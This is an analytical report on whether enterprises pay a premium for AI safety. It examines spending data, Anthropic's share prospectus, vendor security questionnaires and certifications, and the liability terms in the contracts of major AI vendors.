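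Early adopters help explain how Claude spread. Kharazian says Anthropic was popular first with engineers and with "the 'AI guy' on your team", whose colleagues then followed. This doesn't show why the early adopters chose Claude. Some may have chosen it for its safety, though probably more did so for its coding ability.

Brand may also matter. Kharazian's suggestion that Claude had become "cool" is based partly on the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and Ramp's monthly figures allow a rough check of whether that backlash brought Anthropic business customers. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 4.9 percentage points in February, 6.2 in March and 3.8 in April. Anthropic lost its own Pentagon contract on 27 February, so nearly all of February's rise came before the boycott of ChatGPT. If February's pace had continued, March's gain would have been only 1.3 points smaller. The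 dispute was already in the news during February and may have contributed to that month's rise, but businesses were clearly moving to Anthropic before the boycott.

Reliability, the quality Amodei named, can mean either availability or making few harmful errors. Anthropic did badly on availability in the month it was said to have overtaken OpenAI. Ramp described frequent outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's answers. Customers put up with this, so they must have valued something else more. Making few harmful errors is a safety property that protects the buyer, and businesses have good reason to pay for it. But it is also a large part of what makes a coding agent good, and the spending data cannot separate payment for safety from payment for a better coding agent.

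Kharazian describes the top 1% of spenders as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some of the finance firms may be cautious buyers, but young venture-backed companies do not usually pay extra to avoid risk. If safety were the main attraction, one would expect the heaviest spending to come from organisations with the most to lose, such as hospitals and large banks.

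The growth of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which sells the less restricted Grok models, is also evidence against a large role for safety. In October the share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 points, to 6.3%. That was twice Anthropic's gain, and Kharazian calls SpaceXAI the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. He credits a strong coding product and a popular agent, and thinks the company could follow Anthropic's path. SpaceXAI started from a low base, and one good month is limited evidence. But if a vendor with Grok's reputation can grow this way, Anthropic may not have needed a reputation for safety to grow either.

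Safety could still have played a smaller role, as a requirement that a vendor had to meet before a company would consider its model. A company's lawyers may have approved Claude more readily because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and its engineers may then have used Claude because it was good at coding.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Investors can sue a company that sells shares to the public for misleading them, so its share prospectus is a more sober source than its advertising. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, presents safety as a selling point only conditionally, saying that the company's "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises. Lawyers hedge almost every claim in such documents, so the wording is not evidence that the effect is weak. But the filing gives no figures showing that customers pay more for safety, and Anthropic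 would have had good reason to include them if it had them.

The filing gives clearer evidence of how much customers value new models. Models less than six months old earned over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. SaaStr, citing an amended version of the filing, puts that quarter's revenue at $16.96 billion, so these models brought in more than $13.5 billion. Customers seem to favor recent models, though not necessarily the most expensive ones, as Fable's small share shows.

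This matters for safety because one of the main things a cautious developer can do is hold a model back for more testing or until it has better safeguards. Anthropic warns in the filing that delaying releases could slow its capability gains. If it delayed its releases by a month, and a tenth of the spending on its newest models went to rivals for that month, it would lose about $450 million. To make that up within the quarter, it would have to charge customers a little under 3% more for everything else they bought. Customers who feared costly errors might think that cheap, but they would have to pay it to a vendor whose model was a month behind, and there is no evidence in the spending data that they would do so.

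Anthropic does not appear to expect companies to pay more for a safer vendor either. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. Its core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to spend on safety. If Anthropic believed its customers would reward that spending, it would have good reason to advertise it to investors.

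Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives its directors legal room to spend money on safety that customers do not reward.

OpenAI's view of the question is not public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company had filed preliminary papers for a share sale, but it does not have to publish a confidential filing until shortly before it offers the shares. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reported the delay in September, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) has since narrowed the date to the first half of that year. If OpenAI makes the same conditional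 claim in its prospectus about what attracts enterprises, despite its weaker reputation for safety, the claim would be weak evidence of why enterprises choose Anthropic.

### What surveys of buyers measure

Most surveys of business buyers come from firms with something to sell, and they cover use and returns more often than safety. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) shows how much definitions of adoption differ. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations regularly used AI, whereas Ramp saw payments for AI from 55.9% of businesses in September. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of them at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and counted use whether or not anyone paid for it.

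Returns on AI spending have often been disappointing. Axios cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by Bain, another consultancy, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Bain sells advice on how to get more out of such projects, so it benefits from finding that companies get too little. A company that is not yet sure an AI system pays for itself will find it hard to justify paying more for a safer one to avoid losses, unless it has already suffered some.

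Menlo concludes that "money follows capability" because the leading developers' share of spending on deployed AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year. Menlo invests in Anthropic and might have been expected to credit safety if its data had pointed that way, which makes its conclusion somewhat more believable. But developers with the most capable models also tend to have the largest safety teams and the most developed security, so the same figures would fit a market in which buyers paid for assurance.

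### Cheap Chinese models as a test

Anyone can download the numerical parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. They cost far less than the leading American models, but their safeguards are easier to remove because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. How readily American companies adopt them is therefore a rough measure of how much extra those companies will pay for assurance.

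Many companies are adopting Chinese models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in November 2026 on a study by the Republican chairmen of two House committees. The chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. They called the trend a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which suggests they do not expect buyers' own caution to be enough.

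Menlo's figures give a rough estimate of the saving. Open-source models, not all of them Chinese, accounted for 19% of enterprise usage in 2026, up from 11% a year before, but only 4% of spending. If both shares describe the same pool of usage, a unit of work costs between five and six times as much on a closed model as on an open one. The true gap is probably smaller, because companies that run models on their own computers also pay for hardware, which may not be counted as spending on models.

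Businesses still do about four-fifths of their AI work on closed models, which cost several times as much as open ones. They are surely paying in part for the assurance of a vendor that provides support, signs a contract and can be sued. But closed models are also more capable, so any cost-conscious company would send its hardest work to Claude and its routine work to a cheap open model, whatever it thought of safety.

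When a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, no vendor, Chinese or American, sees its data. That is strong protection for a buyer such as a bank or a law firm. But the same model may have weak safeguards against misuse that harms other people. A buyer that cares only about its own risks could reasonably consider the Chinese model the safer purchase, and that choice would not show how much it would pay to protect others.

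Ramp's data can easily miss this shift. Only 0.3% of businesses in its index paid the Chinese developer DeepSeek directly in September, but businesses that download a model or rent it from an American hosting company don't pay its developer directly. Ramp noted in its April results that platforms offering cheap open models were among the fastest-growing vendors it tracked.

### Data that would isolate a safety premium

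Economists who want to know what buyers will pay for one feature of a product often estimate a discrete-choice model, which works from the choices people make among competing products. In a simple version, the value a buyer places on a model is

value = a × capability + b × safety − k × price + everything else

The estimation finds the values of a, b and k that best predict the observed choices, and b/k is the amount of money a buyer would give up for one more unit of safety. Suppose that halving a model's rate of harmful errors adds 0.3 to its value, and that each extra dollar per thousand tasks subtracts 0.2. The safety premium is 0.3/0.2, or $1.50 per thousand tasks. Under the logit, the standard version of this statistical model, a buyer choosing between two otherwise identical AI models, one with half the other's rate of harmful errors, would pick the safer one about 57% of the time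 if they cost the same, and half the time if the safer one cost $1.50 more per thousand tasks.

Ordinary market data will not yield a trustworthy estimate of b because, as with hedonic pricing, the estimate would count a safer vendor's better coding tools or better-liked brand as safety. The effect of price is also hard to estimate. Between late September and late October, Anthropic's price per token rose relative to OpenAI's, and its share of the tokens that Ramp's customers used rose as well, from 56.1% to 59.8%. Anthropic's offering probably improved in some way, but a naive estimate would attribute the gain in share to the higher price.

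The clearest evidence would come from a vendor that sold the same model with and without a particular safety property, at different prices, and published how many customers chose each version. Capability and brand would be the same for both. Researchers could also run a conjoint study, like the work on household devices, with the people who sign AI contracts, and vary error rates, data handling and misuse safeguards separately. Purchasing staff may give safety more weight in their answers than in their purchases, so it would help to compare the answers with real bids, including losing ones.

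Another way to test whether companies pay more for safety is to track the many firms that already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. They can easily shift work between the two, so their spending should respond quickly to news. Suppose one developer reveals a safety failure while its models, prices and capacity stay the same. If these firms then move work to the other developer, and the shift is larger than their usual month-to-month changes, safety is the likely reason. The price cut needed to win them back would measure how much safety is worth to them.

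The kind of failure would matter as much as the size of the change in spending. A leak of customers' files threatens the buyers themselves, while a model that will help a stranger plan an attack mostly threatens other people. If businesses changed their spending after a leak but not after learning that a model would help plan an attack, they would be paying to protect themselves but not others.

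## Security questionnaires and certificates

Before signing with an AI vendor, a large organisation usually reviews how the vendor operates. It sends a security questionnaire, a standard list of questions on security and data handling, and asks for audit reports and certificates to support the answers. A vendor that fails the review can lose the sale however good its product is. The sale can therefore depend on safety, but only on the kinds of safety that the questions cover.

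### From first request to signature

Suppose a university's education faculty wants an AI tutor that a small software company built on a big developer's model. The university sends the company the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a free spreadsheet questionnaire from EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff. More than 250 institutions use it, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for these reviews.

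A few screening questions determine which sections the vendor must complete. The AI section applies to any product that has AI features or will have them within a year. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* explains that several people may need to fill in the file, because the questions range from cybersecurity to accessibility for disabled users.

The vendor also gathers evidence. UpGuard (2026), a vendor-risk company, offers a checklist for firms preparing for the HECVAT. The checklist includes a current SOC 2 audit report, a diagram of how data moves through the product, a penetration test (a simulated attack) by outsiders within the past 12 months, and proof that the vendor has tested its disaster-recovery plan.

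The university's reviewers then score the answers. An asterisk marks the critical questions, and EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* tells reviewers who want a quick evaluation to read only those. Reviewers can change how much a question counts and, according to SaltyCloud, make some items non-negotiable. Wolfia's guide for vendors points out that the vendor doesn't know which ones.

A vendor that gives a bad answer usually gets a chance to address the problem before the buyer refuses. Wolfia describes a returned HECVAT as "a worklist" with the reviewers' notes in the same file. The vendor then fixes each problem or explains what other safeguard it has. For example, if the tutoring company cannot switch off its AI features in an emergency, the university might ask for a switch before signing. The university can also delay the purchase or reject the vendor.

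Several departments may have to approve a purchase. Insight Partners' *Selling AI to Enterprise Buyers*, an investment firm's guide for start-ups, says to expect approvals from IT, finance and legal. For hospitals, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) recommends also involving supply-chain, business-continuity and compliance teams. Each approver can delay the sale but may find it hard to veto. The consultancy RockCyber describes a security reviewer who has about two weeks to assess a purchase that someone on the business side has already decided to make. SaltyCloud reports that 63% of universities have no formal process for managing vendor risk.

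### What the questions cover

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a list of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns these safeguards into questions, with space for the vendor to justify its answers and supply evidence. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 safeguards and 320 questions in the current versions.

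Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of all 243 safeguards in an earlier version of the matrix, which allows a rough count. UpGuard condenses the AI section of the HECVAT into 25 checklist items. The table sorts both lists by subject.

| Subject | AI Controls Matrix, all safeguards | HECVAT, AI checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection, access and encryption | 64 | 9 |
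| How the model behaves, including resistance to manipulation | 16 | 5 |
| Misuse or harm affecting outsiders | 2 | 0 |
| General security, staffing and governance | 161 | 11 |
| Total | 243 | 25 |

About a quarter of the Alliance's safeguards concern data and access, and about 7% concern the model's behaviour. The two that might cover outsiders deal with acceptable use of the service and assessing the AI's impact. No title mentions dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Some items could go in more than one row, and a title such as "Guardrails" may cover more than it suggests, but moving a few items would not change the pattern.

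Part of the reason is that these documents developed from older ones that were not about AI. Bregkou explains that the matrix extends a list for cloud computing, so it still includes data-centre cabling and a policy on clean desks. The HECVAT began as a general security questionnaire, and of its 321 questions, 69 are about privacy and 32 about AI. If the AI questions split in the same proportions as UpGuard's checklist, only about six concern how a model behaves.

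The items on behaviour are often open-ended. One of the Alliance's safeguards reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." Another calls for filtering a model's output for "unwanted behaviour according to organisational policies and applicable laws and regulations". The second safeguard sets no limit on how much harmful output may get through, and the organisation decides what is unwanted beyond what the law forbids.

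In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that a customer tests its AI system with staged attacks (red teaming) and acts on the results. These attacks should suit the customer's business. A bank, for example, would presumably try to trick its chatbot into revealing account details but have little reason to ask it about nerve agents.

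The HECVAT items on behaviour are more concrete. They include human approval for a model's high-risk actions and a limit on how many outside tools one request can set off. Another item, which the table counts under access, is that a language model should have few permissions by default. All three mainly protect the university and the people whose data it holds.

A third common questionnaire is the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, which companies license from Shared Assessments. Its main version has several hundred questions in about twenty subject areas, one of which is AI, according to the vendor-risk company Rescana. If that area is average in size, about one question in twenty is about AI. State of AI, a reference site, lists the topics of the AI questions as transparency, fairness, accountability and regulatory compliance. These could cover some harm to outsiders,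 mostly discrimination.

Buyers who write their own questions also seem to worry most about data. Insight Partners tells start-ups to expect twelve questions on security and data privacy, including where the vendor stores data and whether it trains models on it. Three more questions concern accuracy, and only one of those covers red teaming.

Some safeguards indirectly help outsiders. The matrix covers the protection of model weights, and a thief who copied the weights could strip out the model's refusals and use it to attack anyone. But ReversingLabs, a software-security company, describes model theft as reverse-engineering the developer's algorithms, which mainly harms the developer.

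Buyers can use questionnaires to ask about a model's treatment of other people, if they care about it. The *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) from the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, requests the age, gender, race and socioeconomic status of the people represented in a model's training data. The ACLU's work includes fighting discrimination, so it has moral and reputational reasons for asking that most companies lack.

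A university also has sensible reasons to leave questions about weapons off its form. Its reviewers could not judge the answers, and the tutoring company did not train the model. The model's developer and government testers are much better placed to assess weapons risks. However, the university's purchase then gives the developer no reward for assessing them well.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify

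SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, so UpGuard's checklist has a separate item on whether a vendor's report includes privacy. A buyer needs to read the report itself, because an accountant can issue a report that records failures.

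If the tutoring company allows only three engineers to open students' conversations, the accountant can sample the access records and see whether anyone else did. The accountant would not normally test whether the tutor gives a distressed student dangerous advice.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international management-system standard specifically for AI. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI work, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It also requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, so it covers effects on outsiders more fully than the questionnaires do.

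The auditor certifies the vendor's process and does not measure the model. Suppose that attempts to trick one vendor's model into giving dangerous instructions succeed once in 100 tries, while attempts on another's succeed once in 10,000. Both vendors could hold the certificate if each had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own plan. A buyer who relied on the certificate could not tell them apart, so the safer vendor could not charge that buyer more for its safety, like the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'".

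Certifying a company's process has some merit because models change quickly. An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks, whereas most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. A test of one model would soon be out of date, but a company that has learned to assess risks properly can do so again for the next model. A careful buyer would want both the certificate and recent test results for the model it is buying. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, covers safety and reliability as well as security.

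The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public register called STAR for AI. Vendors reach Level 1 by submitting their own answers to the Alliance's questionnaire, as its *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) explains. Only Level 2 involves an outside audit, but a hurried buyer could easily mistake a Level 1 badge for proof of one.

### What passing is worth to a vendor

Companies that sell compliance products say passing these reviews brings in money. In *AI Safety Is Becoming a Sales Enabler*, Kairinos (2026) says that AI governance "shortens sales cycles, and wins business". Kairinos runs RAIDS AI, which sells monitoring for AI systems, and wrote the article with Drata, which sells compliance software. The article gives no figures for sales, prices or time saved.

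Buyers' statements support a more modest claim, that a completed HECVAT makes a sale faster or more likely. The University of Massachusetts system tells vendors that having one ready "accelerates the entire contract process". On a $600,000-a-year subscription, each month of delay holds up $50,000 of revenue. SaltyCloud says that universities increasingly require a HECVAT for contracts involving regulated data, and that an incomplete one can rule a vendor out before the evaluation begins. Neither organization mentions paying a higher price.

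Meeting an entry requirement like this is most profitable for a vendor while few competitors meet it. Suppose 20 universities each want an AI tutor, will consider only vendors with a certain certificate, and would each bring the chosen vendor $50,000 in profit. The only certified vendor would win all 20 contracts and earn $1 million, and it could probably raise its price. If four equally good vendors had the certificate, each could expect five contracts and $250,000. The certificate would still be worth getting if it cost $100,000, but competition would keep vendors from charging more for it.

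A certificate can also save vendors time if buyers accept it in place of some of their questions. The consultancy IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that one questionnaire takes five to fifteen hours. At ten hours each, a vendor answering 200 a year would spend 2,000 hours on them, roughly one full-time job. Standard forms help because the vendor can reuse its answers. EDUCAUSE closed its shared store of completed HECVATs in July 2025, and vendors now send the file to each university directly.

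To measure the return on certification, a study would need to follow certified vendors and similar uncertified ones, and compare how many bids they win, how long their sales take and what they charge. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because companies often seek a certificate just when they start selling to larger customers, so their sales might have grown anyway.

### Paperwork with a veto attached

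Many people in the industry regard security questionnaires as a formality. The vendor grades itself, wants the sale and knows that the buyer can check few of its answers. IntuitionLabs relays a finding, cited by the compliance company Vanta, that only 34% of professionals who manage vendor risk believe the answers are accurate. These professionals could be too cynical, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the answers are. To learn whether good answers predict good security, researchers would have to compare many vendors' answers with their later breaches.

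In August 2026 EDUCAUSE (2026) held an online session on using generative AI to analyse HECVAT answers and write follow-up questions. If vendors also use AI to write the answers, both sides could finish a review without anyone learning much about the product. But repeated follow-up questions from AI might catch vague answers that a busy reviewer would let through.

The best reply to the paperwork objection is that a veto can change what vendors do even if no buyer pays a higher price. Suppose the university refuses to sign until it can switch off the tutor's AI features. If the switch costs $30,000 to build and the contract is worth $50,000 in profit, the company will build it. It will probably then give the switch to all its customers, including the many who never asked for it, because maintaining two versions is expensive.

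This works when the reviewer can check the answer, as they easily can by trying a switch. It works less well for a claim that a company develops AI responsibly. The pressure on a model's developer is also weaker when it comes through a vendor. HECVAT reviewers expect vendors to vet their AI suppliers, but a small tutoring company has little power to make a big developer change its model, and can at most choose a different one. Developers that sell directly to universities and companies have to answer the reviewers' questions themselves.

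The veto largely doesn't cover dangerous capabilities, even when they are what made buyers nervous. Kairinos links buyers' tougher questions partly to reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that criminals could use against anyone. But Kairinos says buyers now ask how a vendor monitors its AI's outputs, what happens if the model behaves unexpectedly, and how the vendor would respond to an incident. A vendor could answer all of these questions well while selling a model that readily helps strangers break into a hospital's network.

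## Who bears the loss under AI vendor contracts

A vendor that passes a security review still has to agree in the contract what it will pay if its product fails. That promise is better evidence than marketing because it gives the vendor a financial reason to prevent failures. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, liability did far more than reputation to make sellers supply adequate quality.

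The standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer substantial protection against copyright claims but very little against wrong answers, harmful actions by agents or injuries to outsiders.

### Warranties and service levels

A warranty is a promise about a product's quality, and a disclaimer rejects such promises, including some that the law would otherwise read into the sale. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and disclaims any promise that their answers are accurate, complete or free of errors. It warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules. The customer must judge whether the answers suit its purpose and warn its own users to check them.

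OpenAI promises slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it warrants that its services will match their documentation in all important respects. A customer could rely on this warranty if a documented feature didn't work, but it would be little help if the model gave bad advice, because OpenAI also disclaims any guarantee of accuracy in the agreement.

In an online agreement dating from 2019, Microsoft warrants that it will meet its service levels, which are targets such as the share of time a service must be available. If it misses one, the customer's only remedy is whatever the service-level agreement provides, usually a credit on the bill. A 10% credit on a monthly bill of $25,000 is worth $2,500, however much the outage cost the customer. A model can also meet its availability target even if it gives wrong answers all month.

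*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the position of a European consumer. All six sets of terms disclaimed any guarantee of quality or availability, whether the service was free or paid.

### Why copyright is different

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a specified kind of claim. All four vendors indemnify paying business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. If a novelist sues a publisher over text that Claude wrote, Anthropic will defend the publisher and pay any judgment, subject to some exceptions. Google Cloud offers two indemnities, one for the output and one for Google's use of training data.

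OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list six exceptions to the company's protection against claims, including output that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products. Anthropic has similar exceptions, but only to the extent that the change or combination gave rise to the claim. Programmers constantly edit generated code and merge it with their own, so vendors and customers could easily disagree about how much protection is left. Google's terms, as reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, cover only paid use and exclude output that a customer uses after the rights holder has complained.

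OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and Microsoft does the same if the customer interfered with its content filters or other safety systems. If customers can adjust a product's safety systems, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists further safeguards they must install. A company worried about copyright claims therefore has a reason to leave the filters on, and some of those filters may also block output that would harm third parties.

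Vendors are well placed to reduce copyright risk because they choose the training data. Customers also have good reason to ask for protection. The law firm Honigman's article *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that intellectual property accounts for over 23% of generative AI lawsuits.

No comparable indemnity covers what an agent does. OpenAI makes customers responsible for their agents' actions and purchases, and for supervising the agents as closely as the possible consequences require. Microsoft's customers are responsible for the agents they build. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to contracts, reports in *Google Cloud Terms* that Google extended its indemnification clause in October 2026 to breaches involving AI agents. Makers of coding tools set similar terms. Replit's, quoted in *Accountable Agents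 in Software Engineering* (2026), require users to cover any loss the company suffers from their use of the platform.

Microsoft's terms shift the cost of injuries to the customer. They say its online services are not designed for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or damage property or the environment. A customer that uses them this way anyway must cover Microsoft's damages and legal costs from any resulting claim, without limit, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. If a hospital's use of a service injured a patient, the patient could still sue Microsoft, having never signed the contract, but Microsoft could then recover the money from the hospital. If courts enforce the clause and the hospital can pay, Microsoft has less financial reason to prevent such injuries.

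### Caps and what escapes them

A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other under a contract. All four vendors normally set it at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Google's figure comes from a copy of its terms in a report by SaaSGuard (2026), an automated contract scanner. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that OpenAI's cap was still in place in 2026.

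How much a buyer can recover depends as much on the exceptions to the cap as on the cap itself. Honigman says most AI contracts cap indemnities too, so a customer paying $100,000 a year would get at most $100,000 towards a copyright judgment. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms, the cap doesn't apply to copyright indemnities for output. OpenAI also lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms make no such exception, although the law may impose one.

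OpenAI and Anthropic usually exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI drops this exclusion if it breaches its security commitments or its duty of confidentiality. Its customers could then claim for business lost after a leak, but only up to the liability cap unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent. Anthropic's customers could not claim for lost business at all. Anthropic therefore promises slightly less in its standard terms than OpenAI does, despite having the stronger reputation for safety.

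| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty on performance | Matches documentation | None | Generally disclaimed | Meets service levels |
| Copyright claims over output | Vendor pays, with conditions | Vendor pays, with conditions | Vendor pays, with conditions | Vendor pays, with conditions |
| Wrong answers and agents' actions | No indemnity | No indemnity | No indemnity | No indemnity |
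| Injury to outsiders | No indemnity | No indemnity | No indemnity; high-risk use of agents banned | Customer indemnifies Microsoft |
| Usual cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities | Indemnities | Indemnities, violations of intellectual property |

The vendors give customers more protection on data. Anthropic is not allowed to train models on business customers' content, and OpenAI and Microsoft may do so only if the customer agrees or instructs them to. Audit rights are meant to help buyers check that vendors keep these promises. OpenAI will send a customer its latest independent audit report once a year, which is a much weaker right than being able to inspect its systems. If OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, the customer has five business days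 to cancel.

### Whether other vendors offer the same

The most widely cited figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Stanford's legal technology centre, CodeX, published them in 2025. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack compared a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for ordinary online software (software as a service, or SaaS).

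| Term in the vendor's contract | AI vendors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims more rights over data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims, so the four large vendors offer more protection against these claims than most.

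Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, but it may have been as small as 24, the smallest sample that would produce all the percentages for AI vendors (17% is 4 of 24, and 92% is 22 of 24). With a sample of 24, the gaps on documentation and data would still probably be real, but the gap on vendors' caps could easily be chance. Mack is also the chief executive of TermScout, which certifies contracts as fair and so benefits from evidence that many are not. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* acknowledges that nobody knows how to score a contract that doesn't mention AI training.

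Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) has a clearer method. Common Paper, which supplies free standard contracts, analysed 16,140 signed agreements, including non-disclosure agreements, sent by 2,223 companies. Of the software contracts signed in the year to June 2026, 96% capped liability at the fees paid, and almost none had a higher general cap. These companies all started from Common Paper's template, so the uniformity may partly reflect companies leaving the default unchanged.

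The share of contracts that forbid training AI on the customer's data rose from under 1% in 2024 to 14% in 2026. Meanwhile, vendors have begun adding clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output, which shifts more of the risk of AI errors to customers.

### The business answers to its own customers

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

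Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The small-claims tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision does not bind other courts, but it rests on the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for what it tells customers on its own website, whether through a chatbot or a fixed page. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* (Andrews) lists the case among the incidents that have made some insurers wary of AI.

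The ruling did not decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. The airline would have little chance under terms like those of the four large vendors, which do not promise correct answers. The sum was trivial, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake. If this one had told 10,000 passengers the same thing and each had won C$650, the airline would have owed C$6.5 million.

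### Who pays for a $2 million mistake

Suppose a wholesaler pays $300,000 a year for an AI agent that manages its orders. The agent misreads an instruction and cancels thousands of orders. The wholesaler spends $600,000 correcting the error, pays its customers $500,000 in compensation and loses $900,000 in profit, for a total of $2 million.

To recover anything from the vendor, the wholesaler must usually show that the vendor broke a promise or was negligent. If the vendor never promised that the agent would be right, it may owe nothing. Even if the wholesaler can show a breach, perhaps because a documented approval step failed, it cannot claim the lost profit. The cap limits what the vendor pays toward the other $1.1 million to $300,000.

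The table shows how the split would change with the cause of a $2 million loss.

| Cause of the loss | Vendor pays | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake, with no breach by the vendor | $0 | $2 million |
| Agent's mistake, with a breach by the vendor | At most $300,000 | At least $1.7 million |
| Copyright claim that meets the indemnity's conditions | $2 million | $0 |
| Injury claim against Microsoft from a high-risk use | $0 | $2 million |

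Buyers still want safety under these contracts. A wholesaler that bears at least 85% of the loss has a strong reason to pay more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. But it can't tell which agent that is, and the vendor, which might know, has little at stake.

A larger promise could solve this problem. Suppose two vendors each consider promising to pay for any harmful mistake by their agent, up to $2 million. The chance of a $2 million mistake is 1% a year with the ordinary agent and 0.5% with the safer one, so the promise would cost the ordinary agent's vendor an average of $20,000 a year and the safer agent's vendor $10,000. The safer agent's vendor could sell its guarantee for $15,000 a year at a profit, while its rival would lose money at that price. The wholesaler could learn which agent was safer by comparing the two quotes, without testing either agent. If it bought the guarantee,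 it would pay 5% on top of its fees for safety, and the amount would appear on the invoice.

Vendors have good reasons to hesitate before covering customers' losses in full. A fully covered customer may supervise its agent less, though the vendor could reduce that risk by having the customer pay the first $200,000 of any loss. A harder problem is that one faulty update could cause the same mistake for every customer. If 1,000 customers each lost $2 million in the same week, a vendor that covered them in full would owe $2 billion. It would have to hold that much in reserve or find an insurer willing to take the risk.

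The guarantee would also cover only the wholesaler's own losses, including the $500,000 it owes its customers, so the vendor would have no extra reason to prevent harm to anyone else.

### Guarantees of results

Some companies that sell finished agents guarantee their performance. Intercom launched its customer-service agent, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved, so buyers did not pay for conversations that a person had to finish. Intercom later advertised a guarantee, also tied to results, worth up to $1 million.

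Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. By that measure, a seller might have been paid for the Air Canada chatbot's conversation with Moffatt, who got a clear but wrong answer and bought the ticket. A seller paid per resolution can earn as much from a convincing wrong answer as from a right one. It has a strong reason to make its agent helpful, and some reason to make it accurate, because customers who notice a mistake come back to complain.

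Common Paper found some customers negotiating money-back guarantees, but these also fall short as guarantees of safety, because they return only the price of the product and don't cover the damage a mistake causes. The wholesaler could get back its entire $300,000 and still be $1.7 million worse off.

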